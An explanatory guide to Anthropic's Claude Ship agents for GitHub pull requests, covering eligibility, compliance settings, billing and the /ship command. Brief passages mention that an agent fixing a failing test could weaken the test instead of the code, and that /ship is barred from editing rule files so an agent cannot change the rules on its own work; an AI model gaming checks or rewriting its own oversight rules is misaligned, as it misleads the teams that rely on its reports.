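# Claude Ship: who can use it, what it costs and how to set it up on GitHub

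## What Claude Ship does to a pull request

Claude Ship is a set of three AI agents from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that work on pull requests (proposed changes to software) on GitHub. GitHub is a website where software teams store their code and check one another's changes. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task of several steps without a person directing each one. Code Review looks for bugs in a change, PR Steward fixes problems that are holding it up, and Claude Approvals applies a team's written policy on who has to approve it.

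Anthropic launched Claude Ship on 23 November 2026 for organizations on its Team and Enterprise plans. According to the launch post, *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), Code Review was already generally available. PR Steward and Claude Approvals came out that day in beta, meaning customers can use them while Anthropic is still changing them.

### A pull request without Claude Ship

Suppose a developer at an online shop finds that the shop's software rounds sales tax wrongly on some orders. The code is in a repository, which holds the files and the history of every change to them. The team's agreed version is on the repository's default branch, usually called "main". The developer creates a separate branch, corrects three lines there, records the edit as a commit and pushes (uploads) the commit to GitHub.

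Next the developer opens a pull request, which proposes a change to the repository so that others can check it before it becomes part of the main code. Colleagues can see the old lines beside the new ones, in a view called the diff, and comment on any of them. Merging the pull request adds its changes to the branch it targets, usually the default branch.

Opening the pull request also starts CI (continuous integration), a set of automated tests and builds. Here one test fails because it still checks for the total that the old rounding produced. The developer updates the test and pushes again, and CI reruns. Then a colleague reads the diff and points out that refunds go through a separate function with the same fault, so the developer fixes that too and pushes again. Meanwhile someone else has merged an edit to one of the same three lines. Git, the software that keeps the history, cannot combine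 the two versions, so the developer has to resolve this merge conflict by hand.

The repository's branch protection rules on GitHub determine whether the change can now be merged. A common rule requires at least one approving review from a colleague. Another requires certain automated checks, called required checks, to pass. Many teams also keep a file called CODEOWNERS, which lists the people responsible for each part of the code. Once the colleague has approved and the required checks have passed, someone merges the pull request.

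Each step is small, and the main problems are waiting and interruption. A pull request can sit for hours until someone reviews it, repairs a test or gives the last approval (TechRepublic, *Anthropic Claude Ship*, 2026). *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) gives a typical batch of follow-up work: a failed CI run, a review with six comments and a conflict with main. Each task is tiny but takes the developer away from their next piece of work.

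### The same pull request with the three agents

Suppose the shop's team has turned on all three agents. They run in Anthropic's cloud by default, and the team can let them start automatically. A developer can also get much of the same help by using the `/ship` command in a personal Claude Code session. The table shows how the work is divided.

| Agent | What it reads | What it adds to the pull request | What it is not for |
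|---|---|---|---|
| Code Review | The diff, the surrounding code and the team's guidance files | Findings ranked by severity, and a neutral check | Approving a change or blocking its merge |
| PR Steward | Failing checks, merge conflicts and review comments | Commits with fixes, and a comment after each push | Approving or merging |
| Claude Approvals | The team's approval policy, facts about the change and the approvals so far | A check, a comment with reasons and, where the policy allows, an approving review | Finding bugs or fixing them |

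**Code Review** can start as soon as the developer opens the pull request. According to Anthropic's documentation, several agents examine the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, such as logic errors, security vulnerabilities or mistakes in unusual cases. A verification step then checks each suspected bug against what the code does, to filter out false alarms. Code Review removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings and posts them as comments on the relevant lines, with a summary. By default it focuses on bugs that would break the running product and ignores formatting and missing tests. A team can change that focus in `CLAUDE.md`, which holds general instructions for the project, and `REVIEW.md`, which holds instructions for reviews only.

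Each finding carries one of three labels. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Ship*, lists them as Important, Nit and Pre-existing. An Important finding is a bug worth fixing before the merge, and a Nit is a minor point. The refund fault in the shop's code would count as Pre-existing, since it was there before the developer's change. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, a March 2026 post from Anthropic, describes a real example. Code Review was checking a change to the encryption code of TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, when it found an older bug nearby that was wiping the stored encryption keys at every sync.

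A change as short as the shop's may well get no findings. In that March post, Anthropic reported findings on 31% of pull requests under 50 lines, compared with 84% of those over 1,000 lines. A review without findings is weak evidence that the code is sound, because Anthropic warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. Kobie (2026) put that warning in the headline of *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*.

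Even an Important finding does not block a merge. Code Review reports its result to GitHub as a check that always ends as "neutral", so branch protection never blocks on it. A team that wants serious findings to block a merge has to set that up itself, for example by having its own CI read the number of findings at each severity.

**PR Steward** handles the tasks that kept bringing the developer back to the pull request. In the shop's case, it could correct the outdated test, fix the refund function in response to the finding, and resolve the conflict after the colleague's merge. It pushes each fix to the pull request as a commit, then posts a comment explaining what it changed and how to undo it. It can act on feedback from Code Review, other review tools or people. A developer can redirect it by commenting `@claude` with an instruction, or stop it with `@claude stop`.

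Those commits are still worth reviewing, because a failing test can start passing when someone fixes the code or weakens the test, and CI reports the same success either way.

According to *Claude Ship* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report that draws on Anthropic's documentation, PR Steward does not start on drafts (pull requests not yet marked as ready), pull requests from forks (separate copies of a repository) or pull requests that bots open. On the product page, Anthropic says it designed PR Steward to leave approving and merging to the team, and advises requiring the necessary approvals through branch protection. That advice is worth following because a GitHub rule holds even if an agent behaves in a way its designers did not intend.

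**Claude Approvals** determines who still has to approve a pull request. The team writes an approval policy in the repository, at `.claude/approvals.yml`, which sets how many people must approve a change and where Claude may approve. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Approvals*, the agent reads the policy on the default branch, finds the rules that apply to the change, takes the strictest and counts the approvals. It then posts a check whose title shows what is missing, and a comment with the reasons. Where the policy allows, it can also post an approving review.

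The shop's policy might require two people to review any change that touches billing. The author can count as one of them, so the check would be titled something like "Waiting on human review from any person (1/2)" until one colleague approves. The same policy could let Claude alone approve a typo fix in a help page.

An approval from Claude does not mean Claude has reviewed the code. A rule that lets Claude approve does not start a Code Review, so a team that wants one first has to make it a condition. The policy's conditions cannot take CI results into account, so Anthropic tells teams to keep CI as a separate required check. The Claude Approvals check blocks a merge only if the team has made it a required check in GitHub. Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe mode, in which the agent reports what it would decide but approves nothing.

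Once the pull request has its approvals and the required checks have passed, a person can merge it, or GitHub can merge it automatically if the team has set that up. The developer may have returned to the pull request once, to read the fixes, instead of four or five times.

Anthropic bills this work by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. The charges go to the organization's usage credits, a balance for usage billed on top of what its Claude plan includes.

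### Anthropic's example: a fix to the Analytics API documentation

Anthropic uses Claude Ship on many of its own pull requests. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one case that the company has made public. The documentation for the Analytics API, which lets programs fetch usage data, confused a customer. It implied that an Admin key, a type of access credential, could retrieve this data for the Pro and Team plans.

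A product manager on the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, asked Claude Tag whether a fix was already under way. Claude Tag, another Anthropic agent, takes requests in the workplace chat program Slack. It opened a pull request with the correction. Code Review found no blocking issues, a documentation reviewer signed off, and the change passed Claude Approvals and merged that evening.

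A person may have to do very little. In this case, the product manager asked a question and the reviewer approved the change. But this was about as easy a case as the product could get, since the change was to documentation, where mistakes are easy to correct, and a human reviewer still approved it. PR Steward does not appear in the account. Perhaps there was nothing to repair, or the agent would have skipped the pull request anyway, because it does not start on pull requests from bots and Anthropic has Claude Tag open its pull requests under Claude's own GitHub identity.

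### How Claude Ship came about

Code Review is the oldest of the three agents. Anthropic released it in March 2026 as a research preview, an early version for customers to try, citing a shortage of reviewers. Code output per Anthropic engineer had grown by 200% in a year, and reviewers were skimming many pull requests that needed a careful read. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before the company used the tool internally to 54% afterwards. The company wrote at the time that approving pull requests was "still a human call".

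General availability followed by the middle of October, though the exact day is uncertain. On 15 October, claudenews (2026) was already commenting on the "generally available" label in *Anthropic’s code review push looks useful*. In the same post, claudenews says a review takes six to ten minutes, whereas Anthropic had given an average of about 20 in March. Anthropic also says that fewer than 1% of findings are incorrect, but claudenews is sceptical and wants someone independent to test the figure. That scepticism is reasonable because in March Anthropic described the figure as the share of findings that engineers marked as wrong, and engineers may not mark every incorrect finding.

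Since the launch on 23 November, Claude Approvals has been able to approve pull requests in place of a human, within limits that each team writes down. Code Review itself still approves nothing. Cornelißen notes that GitHub had already introduced approvals by its own AI assistant, Copilot, in September.

In November, Anthropic gave a stronger version of the reason it gave in March. Most teams want a person to approve every change, which is manageable when people write all the code, but agents now write much of it. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code. In the large shared repository Anthropic uses for other work, the number of changes landing each day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Reading all of them line by line is close to impossible at that rate.

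Anthropic's main evidence that agents can take over much of the reading also comes from the Claude Code team. Between June and September, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. These figures are encouraging, but customers should not expect to match them just by turning on Claude Ship, because the team also runs a separate security review, repeats its checks on the latest code just before each merge, and releases changes gradually so it can withdraw them quickly. An open finding from Claude's review also blocks a merge on the Claude Code team, but not in the Code Review that customers get.

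## Checking whether an organization can use it

Whether an organization can use Claude Ship depends on its Claude plan, where it keeps its code, and the compliance settings of its Claude account. It makes sense to check them in that order, because the plan takes a minute to look up, while the compliance settings may require a conversation with a lawyer or with Anthropic. The rules below come from the launch on 23 November 2026, except where an older source is named.

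### Is the organization on a Team or Enterprise plan?

Claude Ship requires a Team or Enterprise plan. Free, Pro and Max do not qualify, nor does Ultra, which Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists with Pro and Max. Code Review has also required a Team or Enterprise plan since its preview in March.

The plan has to belong to the organization. A company whose developers each pay for their own Pro account does not qualify.

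Some companies have no Claude plan and instead pay for Anthropic's API (its service for programs that call the models directly) or buy access through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Anthropic classes Claude Approvals as a feature that needs a Claude subscription, so these companies would first need a Team or Enterprise plan. They could still use Amazon or Google for the rest of their work in Claude Code.

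People on an eligible plan who lack admin rights can try the `/ship` command. Developers on other plans can run `/code-review` in their own terminal to check a change. It can post its findings on the pull request and doesn't need the GitHub connection that Code Review needs. According to Anthropic, it follows the project's `CLAUDE.md` but does not read `REVIEW.md`.

### Is the code on github.com?

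Claude Approvals works on github.com, including GitHub Enterprise Cloud, the paid version that GitHub hosts for large companies. The quickest way to check is to look at a repository's web address. If it starts with github.com, the organization meets this requirement.

With GitHub Enterprise Server, a company runs its own copy of GitHub on its own machines. Claude Approvals isn't available there under the launch terms, but Code Review may be. Anthropic's *Claude Code with GitHub Enterprise Server* says Team and Enterprise customers can get automated code reviews once an Owner, one of the administrator roles in a Claude organization, has connected the company's server. Those instructions predate Claude Ship, so they don't settle whether PR Steward works there. A company with all its code on such a server should plan on Code Review at most, unless Anthropic confirms that PR Steward works too.

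It is less clear whether Claude Ship supports GitHub's data-residency option, a form of Enterprise Cloud in which the customer chooses the region where GitHub stores its code. Read literally, Anthropic's wording, "github.com, including GitHub Enterprise Cloud," excludes it, because its repositories have addresses ending in ghe.com. CodeRabbit, which sells a competing review tool, sends data-residency customers to its setup instructions for self-hosted GitHub. GitHub's own startup offer is open to standard Enterprise Cloud accounts on GitHub.com but not to enterprises with data residency.

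In October, however, claudenews reported that Code Review works with data residency, although Anthropic withholds its promotional credits from those customers. This evidence is thin because it comes from a short commentary written more than a month before the launch. Code Review probably works with data residency and Claude Approvals probably does not, but a company that uses data residency should get Anthropic's answer in writing. The question matters most in Europe, where claudenews notes that many companies choose this option because they care where their code is stored.

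None of the three agents works with code on GitLab or any other host besides GitHub. A team on GitLab can run Claude in its own CI. The team can also use `/code-review`, which posts its findings as a single note on a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request). This requires Claude Code 2.1.257 or later and GitLab's command-line tool, `glab`. Neither option replaces PR Steward or Claude Approvals.

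A company with only some of its code on github.com can use Claude Ship for that code and leave the rest as it is, because teams turn the agents on one repository at a time.

### Do the organization's compliance settings exclude it?

An organization cannot use Claude Approvals if it has Zero Data Retention, the HIPAA configuration or customer-managed encryption keys. FERPA and Access Transparency settings prevent it from starting Claude Approvals. Most companies have none of these, but those that do often cannot give them up because a law or a customer contract requires them.

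Under Zero Data Retention (ZDR), Anthropic does not keep a customer's prompts or Claude's responses. Anthropic offers ZDR for Claude Code on the Enterprise plan. The terms for Claude Approvals do not explain the exclusion, but Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives the general principle that a feature may be eligible for ZDR if it does not need to store prompts or responses. That probably explains the exclusion, since an agent that returns to a pull request after each push would presumably have to keep some record of its earlier work.

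For its API, Anthropic now distinguishes "Legacy ZDR" from a newer arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, or "EFS ZDR". The terms for Claude Approvals mention only Zero Data Retention (ZDR), so a customer with the newer arrangement should ask whether the exclusion applies.

HIPAA is the US law that protects patients' health information. A hospital that shares such information with a supplier needs a contract called a business associate agreement (BAA). For a BAA with Anthropic to cover Claude Code, the organization's Primary Owner must also apply the HIPAA configuration, according to Anthropic. This configuration covers Claude Code in the terminal and in the desktop app, and is currently available only to organizations with an Anthropic account team.

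At least part of the exclusion is contractual, because Anthropic's BAA doesn't cover features in beta, and PR Steward and Claude Approvals are both in beta. Code Review has left beta, so that reason no longer applies to it. However, its preview terms put it outside the BAA and barred any organization with the HIPAA configuration, and a hospital can't infer from general availability that this has changed.

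With customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK), the customer controls the keys that encrypt its stored data and can cut off access by withdrawing them. Anthropic lists CMEK as an exclusion without giving a reason.

FERPA is the US law that protects students' education records, so this setting mainly concerns schools and universities. Cloud companies generally use "Access Transparency" to mean giving customers a record of when the provider's staff look at their data. Anthropic writes "can't start" for these two settings and "not available" for the others. The difference may matter to an organization that was already using Claude Approvals when it adopted one of these settings, but a new customer cannot use the agent in either case.

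These rules all come from the Claude Approvals documentation. For Code Review, the preview terms excluded ZDR and the HIPAA configuration and did not mention encryption keys. An organization with any of the three settings that rule out Claude Approvals should assume that it cannot use PR Steward or Code Review either, until Anthropic confirms otherwise, because both agents also read its code in Anthropic's cloud. FERPA and Access Transparency are less of an obstacle. Anthropic describes them as limits on starting Claude Approvals, so a university may well be able to use the other two agents.

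### What beta status means

Code Review is generally available, although Anthropic describes Claude Ship as a whole as being in beta. A company that does not allow beta software near its production code can therefore adopt Code Review alone. PR Steward and Claude Approvals are in public beta, so eligible organizations do not need an invitation.

The main risk of a beta is that the rules change after a team has come to rely on them. Code Review changed a good deal during its own preview:

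- Until July 2026, the comment `@claude review` also signed the pull request up for another review, billed separately, after every later push. It now starts a single review.
- GitHub's "Re-run" button had no effect on Code Review at first. Later it started a fresh review, except on pull requests from forks.
- `REVIEW.md` began as the highest-priority instruction for every agent in the review. Anthropic later described it as guidance that agents receive alongside the default instructions.

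None of these changes could by itself cause bad code to be merged, since Code Review neither approves nor blocks pull requests. A similar change to Claude Approvals would be more serious because it could affect which pull requests merge without human review. A team that lets Claude approve pull requests should reread the documentation regularly during the beta.

### Which documentation is current

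Anthropic's older help pages can mislead someone who finds them through a search. *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* describes Code Review as a research preview and lists zero data retention as the only compliance exclusion. An early version of the developer documentation has the same terms, and a later version adds the HIPAA configuration and the business associate agreement to the exclusions.

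The launch post gives the current status of Code Review, which is generally available. Claude Approvals has the fullest recent compliance list, which adds encryption keys, FERPA and Access Transparency. Where two lists differ, it is safer to follow the longer one, because an organization that wrongly assumes it is eligible could put its code outside the protections it has promised its customers. If it wrongly assumes it is excluded, it loses a few days while it asks Anthropic.

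### The result for each agent

The table combines Anthropic's terms with the cautious assumptions explained above.

| | Code Review | PR Steward | Claude Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Generally available | Public beta | Public beta |
| Claude plan | Team or Enterprise | Team or Enterprise | Team or Enterprise |
| github.com, including standard Enterprise Cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enterprise Cloud with data residency | Probably; confirm with Anthropic | Unconfirmed | Probably not; confirm with Anthropic |
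| GitHub Enterprise Server | Yes, according to instructions that predate the launch | Unconfirmed | No |
| GitLab and other hosts | No | No | No |
| ZDR or HIPAA configuration | No, according to the preview terms | Assume not | No |
| Customer-managed encryption keys | Assume not | Assume not | No |
| FERPA or Access Transparency settings | Probably; confirm with Anthropic | Probably; confirm with Anthropic | Cannot start it |

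### A startup on the Team plan

Suppose a startup has 15 people, a Team plan and all its repositories on github.com. It passes the first two tests and probably passes the third, because Anthropic offers its HIPAA-ready service and ZDR for Claude Code on the Enterprise plan. The startup can use all three agents, but it cannot claim the launch credits, which are for Enterprise customers.

If a large customer later insisted on Zero Data Retention, the startup might move to Enterprise and turn the setting on. It would then lose Claude Approvals and probably the other two agents. A team that expects such a contract should make sure it can still review and merge code without Claude Ship. That includes recording who must approve what somewhere other than in a policy file that only one vendor's agent can apply.

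### A hospital group with the HIPAA configuration

A hospital group on the Enterprise plan with its code on github.com also passes the first two tests, but its HIPAA configuration rules out Claude Approvals. The group should assume that Code Review and PR Steward are ruled out too. Anthropic applies the exclusion to the whole organization, including repositories that contain no patient data.

Removing the configuration would not help much, because the BAA would then cover Claude Code only if the group has Zero Data Retention, which also excludes Claude Approvals. So a group that needs the BAA to cover Claude Code can't use Claude Approvals.

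The group could ask Anthropic about a second Claude organization, without the HIPAA configuration, for code that has nothing to do with patients. The BAA covers only the organization that accepted it, so it would not protect anything in the second one. The group would have to be sure that no patient information could get in, including through test data or error logs pasted into a pull request. For most hospitals, faster code review is probably not worth that risk.

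A better option for now is `/code-review` in the terminal, since the HIPAA configuration covers Claude Code there. Developers should avoid its `ultra` setting, which runs the review as a cloud session, unless Anthropic confirms that the BAA covers it. They would get a list of likely bugs before a colleague reads the change, but would still have to fix failing tests and find approvers themselves. The group should check for rule changes in the Implementation Guide for HIPAA Entities on Anthropic's Trust Center, which Anthropic treats as the authoritative list of each feature's status.

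## What each agent charges for, and who pays

The organization pays for Claude Ship, no matter which developer's pull request the agents work on. Anthropic bills Code Review's tokens to the organization's usage credits, not to the usage included in its Claude plan.

According to press coverage of the launch, the same rule applies to PR Steward and Claude Approvals. Anthropic's Claude Approvals page also covers billing, and it would help whoever manages the budget to read it before anyone turns on the two beta agents.

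Anthropic bills usage credits at its standard API rates, which are prices per million tokens. A review that finds no bugs still costs money, because the agents have to read the code. Anthropic also bills companies for Code Review if they get Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

### Seat prices on the Team and Enterprise plans

The metered charges are added to a fixed price for each seat (each person on the plan). These are US prices before tax.

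| Seat | Monthly price, paid annually | Monthly price, paid monthly | Includes usage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team, Standard | $20 | $25 | Yes |
| Team, Premium | $100 | $125 | Yes, a larger allowance |
| Enterprise | $20 | Not offered | No |

The Team prices come from Anthropic's help pages. Morph, a software vendor, checked them against Anthropic's pricing page on 9 November 2026. ChangeRadar's price tracker, *Claude · Anthropic*, recorded an Enterprise price of $20 on Anthropic's pricing page on 22 August. Runbear, another software vendor, gives the same price for November.

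A Team plan can have 2 to 150 seats. Morph puts the Enterprise minimum at 20 seats for customers who sign up on their own and 50 for those who buy through Anthropic's sales team. Runbear gives a minimum of 20 without making that distinction.

The 15-person startup described earlier would pay $300 a month for Standard seats on an annual Team plan. If it moved to Enterprise, it would have to buy 20 seats. Those would cost $4,800 for the year, paid upfront, and the price doesn't include any usage.

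The lack of included usage makes a real difference to how Claude Ship fits into the bill. On a Team plan, developers' everyday work with Claude comes out of an allowance, and Claude Ship may be the first thing the company pays for by the token. On a current Enterprise plan, everything is already metered. Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* describes two ways to pay:

- **Self-serve customers** buy credits in advance, and the whole organization shares the balance. When it reaches zero, usage stops for everyone until someone with billing rights buys more.
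- **Customers who buy through the sales team** get an invoice each month for what they used. So do self-serve customers who bought the plan through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's software store.

If Claude Ship draws on the same credits as a self-serve customer's developers, as Anthropic's terms suggest, a busy week of automatic reviews could use up the balance and leave those developers unable to use Claude Code. Invoiced customers have no balance to run out, so they may not notice heavy use until the bill arrives, unless they have set a spending limit.

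Some Enterprise customers on older contracts still have Standard and Premium seats that include usage. Anthropic will move these customers to the single Enterprise seat at their next renewal. An organization that wants all its processing done in the US pays 1.1 times the standard rates on recent models.

Team customers also get a monthly credit, but they should assume it will not pay for Claude Ship. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* sets the credit at $20 per Standard seat and $100 per Premium seat, up to $500 for the whole team. The startup would get $300 a month. This credit goes into a separate account for building software on Anthropic's API and does not cover extra usage in Claude Code. The terms do not mention Claude Ship, but Claude Ship uses the other balance.

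### Code Review: a charge for every run

Each Code Review run is charged separately. For each repository, an Owner chooses whether reviews run once when a pull request opens or leaves draft status, after every push, or only when someone asks. Reviewing after every push costs the most, because a pull request with six pushes gets about six reviews.

Developers can add further runs, whatever the Owner has chosen:

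| Action on the pull request | Reviews it adds |
|---|---|
| Commenting `@claude review` | One |
| Commenting `@claude review always` | One now, and one after each later push |
| Clicking "Re-run" on the Code Review check | One |
| Rating a finding, replying to it or resolving its thread | None |

Only people with write access to the repository can start a review by commenting. Code Review never starts automatically on a pull request from a fork, and the `always` command adds no later reviews there. These limits protect open-source projects, where strangers often propose changes from forks and could otherwise run up the bill by pushing repeatedly.

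If someone comments `@claude review` while a review is already running, a second review starts after the first finishes. The organization can therefore pay for two reviews when two colleagues each ask for one within a few minutes. Code Review also retries some interrupted reviews automatically. A review that fails partway may still cost something, since it has already used tokens.

The cost of a run depends on the size of the change, the complexity of the codebase and the number of suspected bugs the agents have to verify. During the preview, Anthropic put the average at $15 to $25 a run, roughly the monthly price of a Standard seat. The repository's review level (Quick, Standard or Deep) should affect the cost too, because a deeper review presumably uses more tokens.

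### PR Steward: a charge for work on fixes

PR Steward costs money when it works on a problem, because it uses tokens to read the failing test or the reviewer's comment, find the relevant code and write a fix. Even a one-line fix can be expensive if the cause is hard to find.

In manual mode, PR Steward starts only when a developer comments `@claude steward`. When it starts automatically, it can incur charges while the developer is doing something else. Anthropic's product page says PR Steward keeps pull requests up to date as the main branch changes, so a pull request that stays open for two weeks in a busy repository could need several rounds of paid work even if its author never touches it.

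PR Steward can also add to the Code Review bill. It pushes its fixes, and in a repository where Code Review runs on every push, each one should start another review. That review may produce new findings for PR Steward to fix.

A team can shorten this cycle by telling Code Review in `REVIEW.md` to report only Important findings after the first review. PR Steward would then have fewer minor points to work on, but each push would still start a review. The more reliable way to save money is to run Code Review once per pull request and ask for a second review when the fixes are finished.

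Every push also reruns the team's CI. If the team pays for CI by the minute, the cost of those runs will appear on its CI provider's bill.

### Claude Approvals: no base charge, but other costs

Claude Approvals doesn't charge for reading the policy, counting approvals or posting the result, but a policy can still create costs in two ways.

One cost to the organization is the tokens a model uses to run classifiers. A classifier is a question about the change, written in plain language, that the model answers. For example, a team might ask how risky a change is and require a second person to approve the risky ones. Rules based on simple facts, such as the number of changed lines or the branch the pull request targets, don't need a model, so they are cheaper where they work well enough.

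The other is through Code Review. A policy can make one person's approval enough for a change to test files, provided Code Review passes. Such a policy starts a review, which the organization pays for as usual.

Both costs apply in observe mode. The agent still has to work out what it would have decided, so a team that tries out a policy for a month will pay for a month of classifiers and any reviews the policy needs. A team that has set Code Review to run only on request might not expect these charges.

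A rule that merely lets Claude approve adds no review charge, because it doesn't start a review. Anthropic's example policy includes the line `advisory: [claude/code_review]`, which keeps automatic reviews running. This suggests that a policy without the line may turn them off. A team whose bill falls after it adds a policy may want to check whether Code Review is still running.

Once an organization completes the setup, anyone who can merge a policy file into a repository's default branch can turn on Claude Approvals there. A developer could therefore add a policy with several classifiers, and start these charges, without asking the person who pays the bill. An Owner can turn the agent off for the whole organization.

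### The `/ship` command: ordinary Claude Code usage

The `/ship` command counts as ordinary Claude Code usage. On a Team plan, it uses the allowance included in the developer's seat. The company pays extra only if the developer uses up that allowance and the company has agreed to pay for more.

That makes `/ship` a cheap way for a Team customer to try this kind of help. The saving is smaller on a current Enterprise plan, where Anthropic also charges by the token for ordinary Claude Code usage. Developers on either plan can type `/usage` to see what has been using up their limits, according to Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*.

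The agents in the repository stay on when someone uses `/ship`. If Code Review runs there after every push, a push from a `/ship` session will start a review, and the organization will pay for it.

### The charges for one pull request with three pushes

In the online shop's sales-tax fix, suppose Code Review runs after every push and PR Steward starts automatically. Claude Approvals is in observe mode, and its policy uses one classifier and requires Code Review to pass.

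| What happens | What the organization pays for |
|---|---|
| The developer pushes the branch (first push) | Nothing, because there is no pull request yet |
| The developer opens the pull request | First review; classifier |
| A test fails, and Code Review finds the fault in the refund function | Nothing further |
| PR Steward fixes both problems and pushes (second push) | PR Steward's work; second review; probably the classifier again |
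| A colleague merges a conflicting change | Nothing yet |
| PR Steward resolves the conflict and pushes (third push) | PR Steward's work; third review; probably the classifier again |
| A colleague approves the pull request | Probably nothing |
| The developer merges it | Nothing |

The organization pays for three reviews, two rounds of fixes and up to three answers from the classifier, assuming the policy uses the review each push has already started instead of starting another. The developer pushed only once, so a team that estimates its bill from how often people push will underestimate it.

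If the shop had chosen one review per pull request and had no approval policy, it would have paid for one review and the same two rounds of fixes. If it had set Code Review to run only on request, it would have paid only for the reviews someone asked for. But the approval policy requires Code Review to pass, which may lead to reviews that the repository's own setting would have avoided.

### How GitHub Copilot code review differs

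GitHub's own AI reviewer, Copilot code review, has usually counted each review against the Copilot allowance of the person who requested it or, if the review started automatically, the author of the pull request. On 8 October 2026, GitHub added an option to bill the organization instead, which is similar to Claude Ship's single budget for everyone's reviews. With individual allowances, a developer who requests a lot of reviews mostly uses up their own share, whereas with Claude Ship they spend the organization's shared budget.

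## Trying it on one's own pull requests with /ship

A developer without admin rights can try much of this alone by typing commands in Claude Code, even before the organization turns on any of the agents. Most of the details below come from Osmani's guide, published on Anthropic's developer blog on 24 November 2026.

The `/ship` command comes with the latest version of Claude Code. When Pogorelec wrote about it on the same day, Anthropic was still rolling it out there and in the desktop app. Typing `/` shows which commands a developer has. If `/ship` is missing, the developer can first try updating Claude Code, but this may not help everyone because some commands depend on the user's platform, plan and environment, according to *Commands*, Anthropic's reference list for Claude Code.

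### Three commands

| Command | What it does | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| `/code-review` | Looks for bugs in a change | Before pushing |
| `/ship` | Opens a pull request, reviews it and works on the problems that follow | When the change is ready |
| `/steward` | Looks after a pull request that is already open | After opening one by hand |

All three run in the developer's own session, a conversation with Claude Code that can read and edit the code on the developer's machine. They count as ordinary Claude Code usage. `/ship` probably does nothing while the laptop is shut, whereas PR Steward by default runs in Anthropic's cloud and keeps working.

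Someone who needs fixes overnight can use `/autofix-pr`, which starts a cloud session that watches the current branch's pull request. It requires GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, and access to Claude Code's cloud sessions. According to Anthropic, its default instruction is to fix every CI failure and review comment. A developer can narrow that with, for example, `/autofix-pr only fix failing tests`.

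`/ship` partly overlaps with `/steward` because it also accepts the number of an existing pull request. The main difference seems to be that `/ship` first commits pending changes and reviews the result. If so, `/steward` is safer for a developer who has started editing something else since opening the pull request.

### Looking for bugs before pushing

Osmani recommends `/code-review` to anyone who tries only one of these commands. A bug fixed before pushing is less likely to come back as a review comment or a failed check.

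By default, the command reviews uncommitted edits and any commits that are ahead of the branch's upstream, which is usually its copy on GitHub. Once a developer has pushed everything, there may be nothing to review. They can then name a target, which Anthropic says can be a file, a branch, a pull request number or a range such as `main...tax-fix`.

The review runs in the background, and the findings appear in the conversation when it finishes. It looks for bugs and may also suggest ways to simplify the code. A separate command, `/security-review`, looks for vulnerabilities and is also worth running on changes to logins or payments.

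A developer can set the effort anywhere from `low` to `max`. At `low` and `medium`, Claude reports only the findings it is most confident about. From `high` upwards, it also reports some it is less sure of. Claude Code reuses the last level the developer typed, even in a new session, so someone who checked a help page at `low` should type `/code-review high` before checking the payment code.

These additions change what happens to the findings or where the review runs:

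- `--fix` applies the findings to the developer's files. Claude Code's undo command, `/rewind`, does not reverse these edits if the review ran in the background, so it is best to commit first.
- `--comment` posts the findings on the pull request, where colleagues can see them.
- `--max-findings` limits how many findings Claude reports.
- `ultra` runs a deeper review in the cloud. It requires a claude.ai login and may cost extra. Organizations with Zero Data Retention get a local review instead.

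### What `/ship` does, step by step

If the branch has no pull request yet, `/ship` works as follows:

1. It commits the pending changes, creating a branch if necessary, and Claude writes the commit message. Claude Code announces the commit beforehand, and the developer can press Esc to cancel it.
2. It pushes the branch and opens the pull request as the developer.
3. It runs `/code-review`, unless the team's Code Review agent has already reviewed the commit, and fixes the findings it judges valid.
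4. It watches the pull request for up to seven days and works on failing checks, merge conflicts and review comments. It stops sooner if someone merges or closes the pull request.

The review comes after the push, so colleagues may see a bug before Claude fixes it. Running `/code-review` first reduces that risk. The findings Claude decides not to fix are also worth reading, because a bug it wrongly dismisses will stay in the code.

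Because the pull request appears under the developer's name, colleagues may assume that the developer wrote and understood every line. It is fairer to tell them which commits came from Claude. GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, so the developer cannot give a required approval.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `/ship high` | Works at high effort |
| `/ship 41` | Works on pull request 41 |
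| `/ship +license-bot` | Also reads comments from a bot called `license-bot` |
| `/ship stop` | Stops watching the pull request |

Stopping does not remove commits that are already on GitHub. The developer can undo one with `git revert`, which adds a new commit that reverses it.

### Which files it commits

Osmani warns that the first step sometimes surprises people because `/ship` commits as if the developer had run `git add -A`, which picks up every new, edited and deleted file in the repository. A developer who has corrected one function may also have a debugging script, a half-finished experiment and a spreadsheet of real orders in the same folder. All of them could end up in the pull request.

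Running `git status` first shows which files have changed, and `/diff` in Claude Code shows the edits. The developer can then move unwanted new files out of the repository and set unfinished edits aside with `git stash push` followed by the file names. Files listed in `.gitignore` stay out of the commit unless Git already tracks them.

This is much easier to do before the push than after, because deleting a file in a later commit leaves it in the repository's history. If the file contained a password, someone has to change that password.

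`/ship` doesn't commit changes to files whose names suggest they contain secrets, or to files that set rules: `CLAUDE.md`, `REVIEW.md` and anything in `.claude/` or `.github/`.

The check for secrets is based on the file's name. It may well catch `.env`, a common place for passwords, but a password pasted into `test.py` would probably get through. A file that contains real secrets should be listed in `.gitignore`, not committed by hand after the check blocks it.

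It makes sense that `/ship` won't touch rule files, because an agent could otherwise change the rules that apply to its own work. The `.github/` folder usually holds the team's CI instructions, and `.claude/` holds the approval policy. A developer who has edited one of these files has to commit it by hand before running `/ship`. If a check fails because of a mistake in the CI instructions, the developer will probably have to fix that too.

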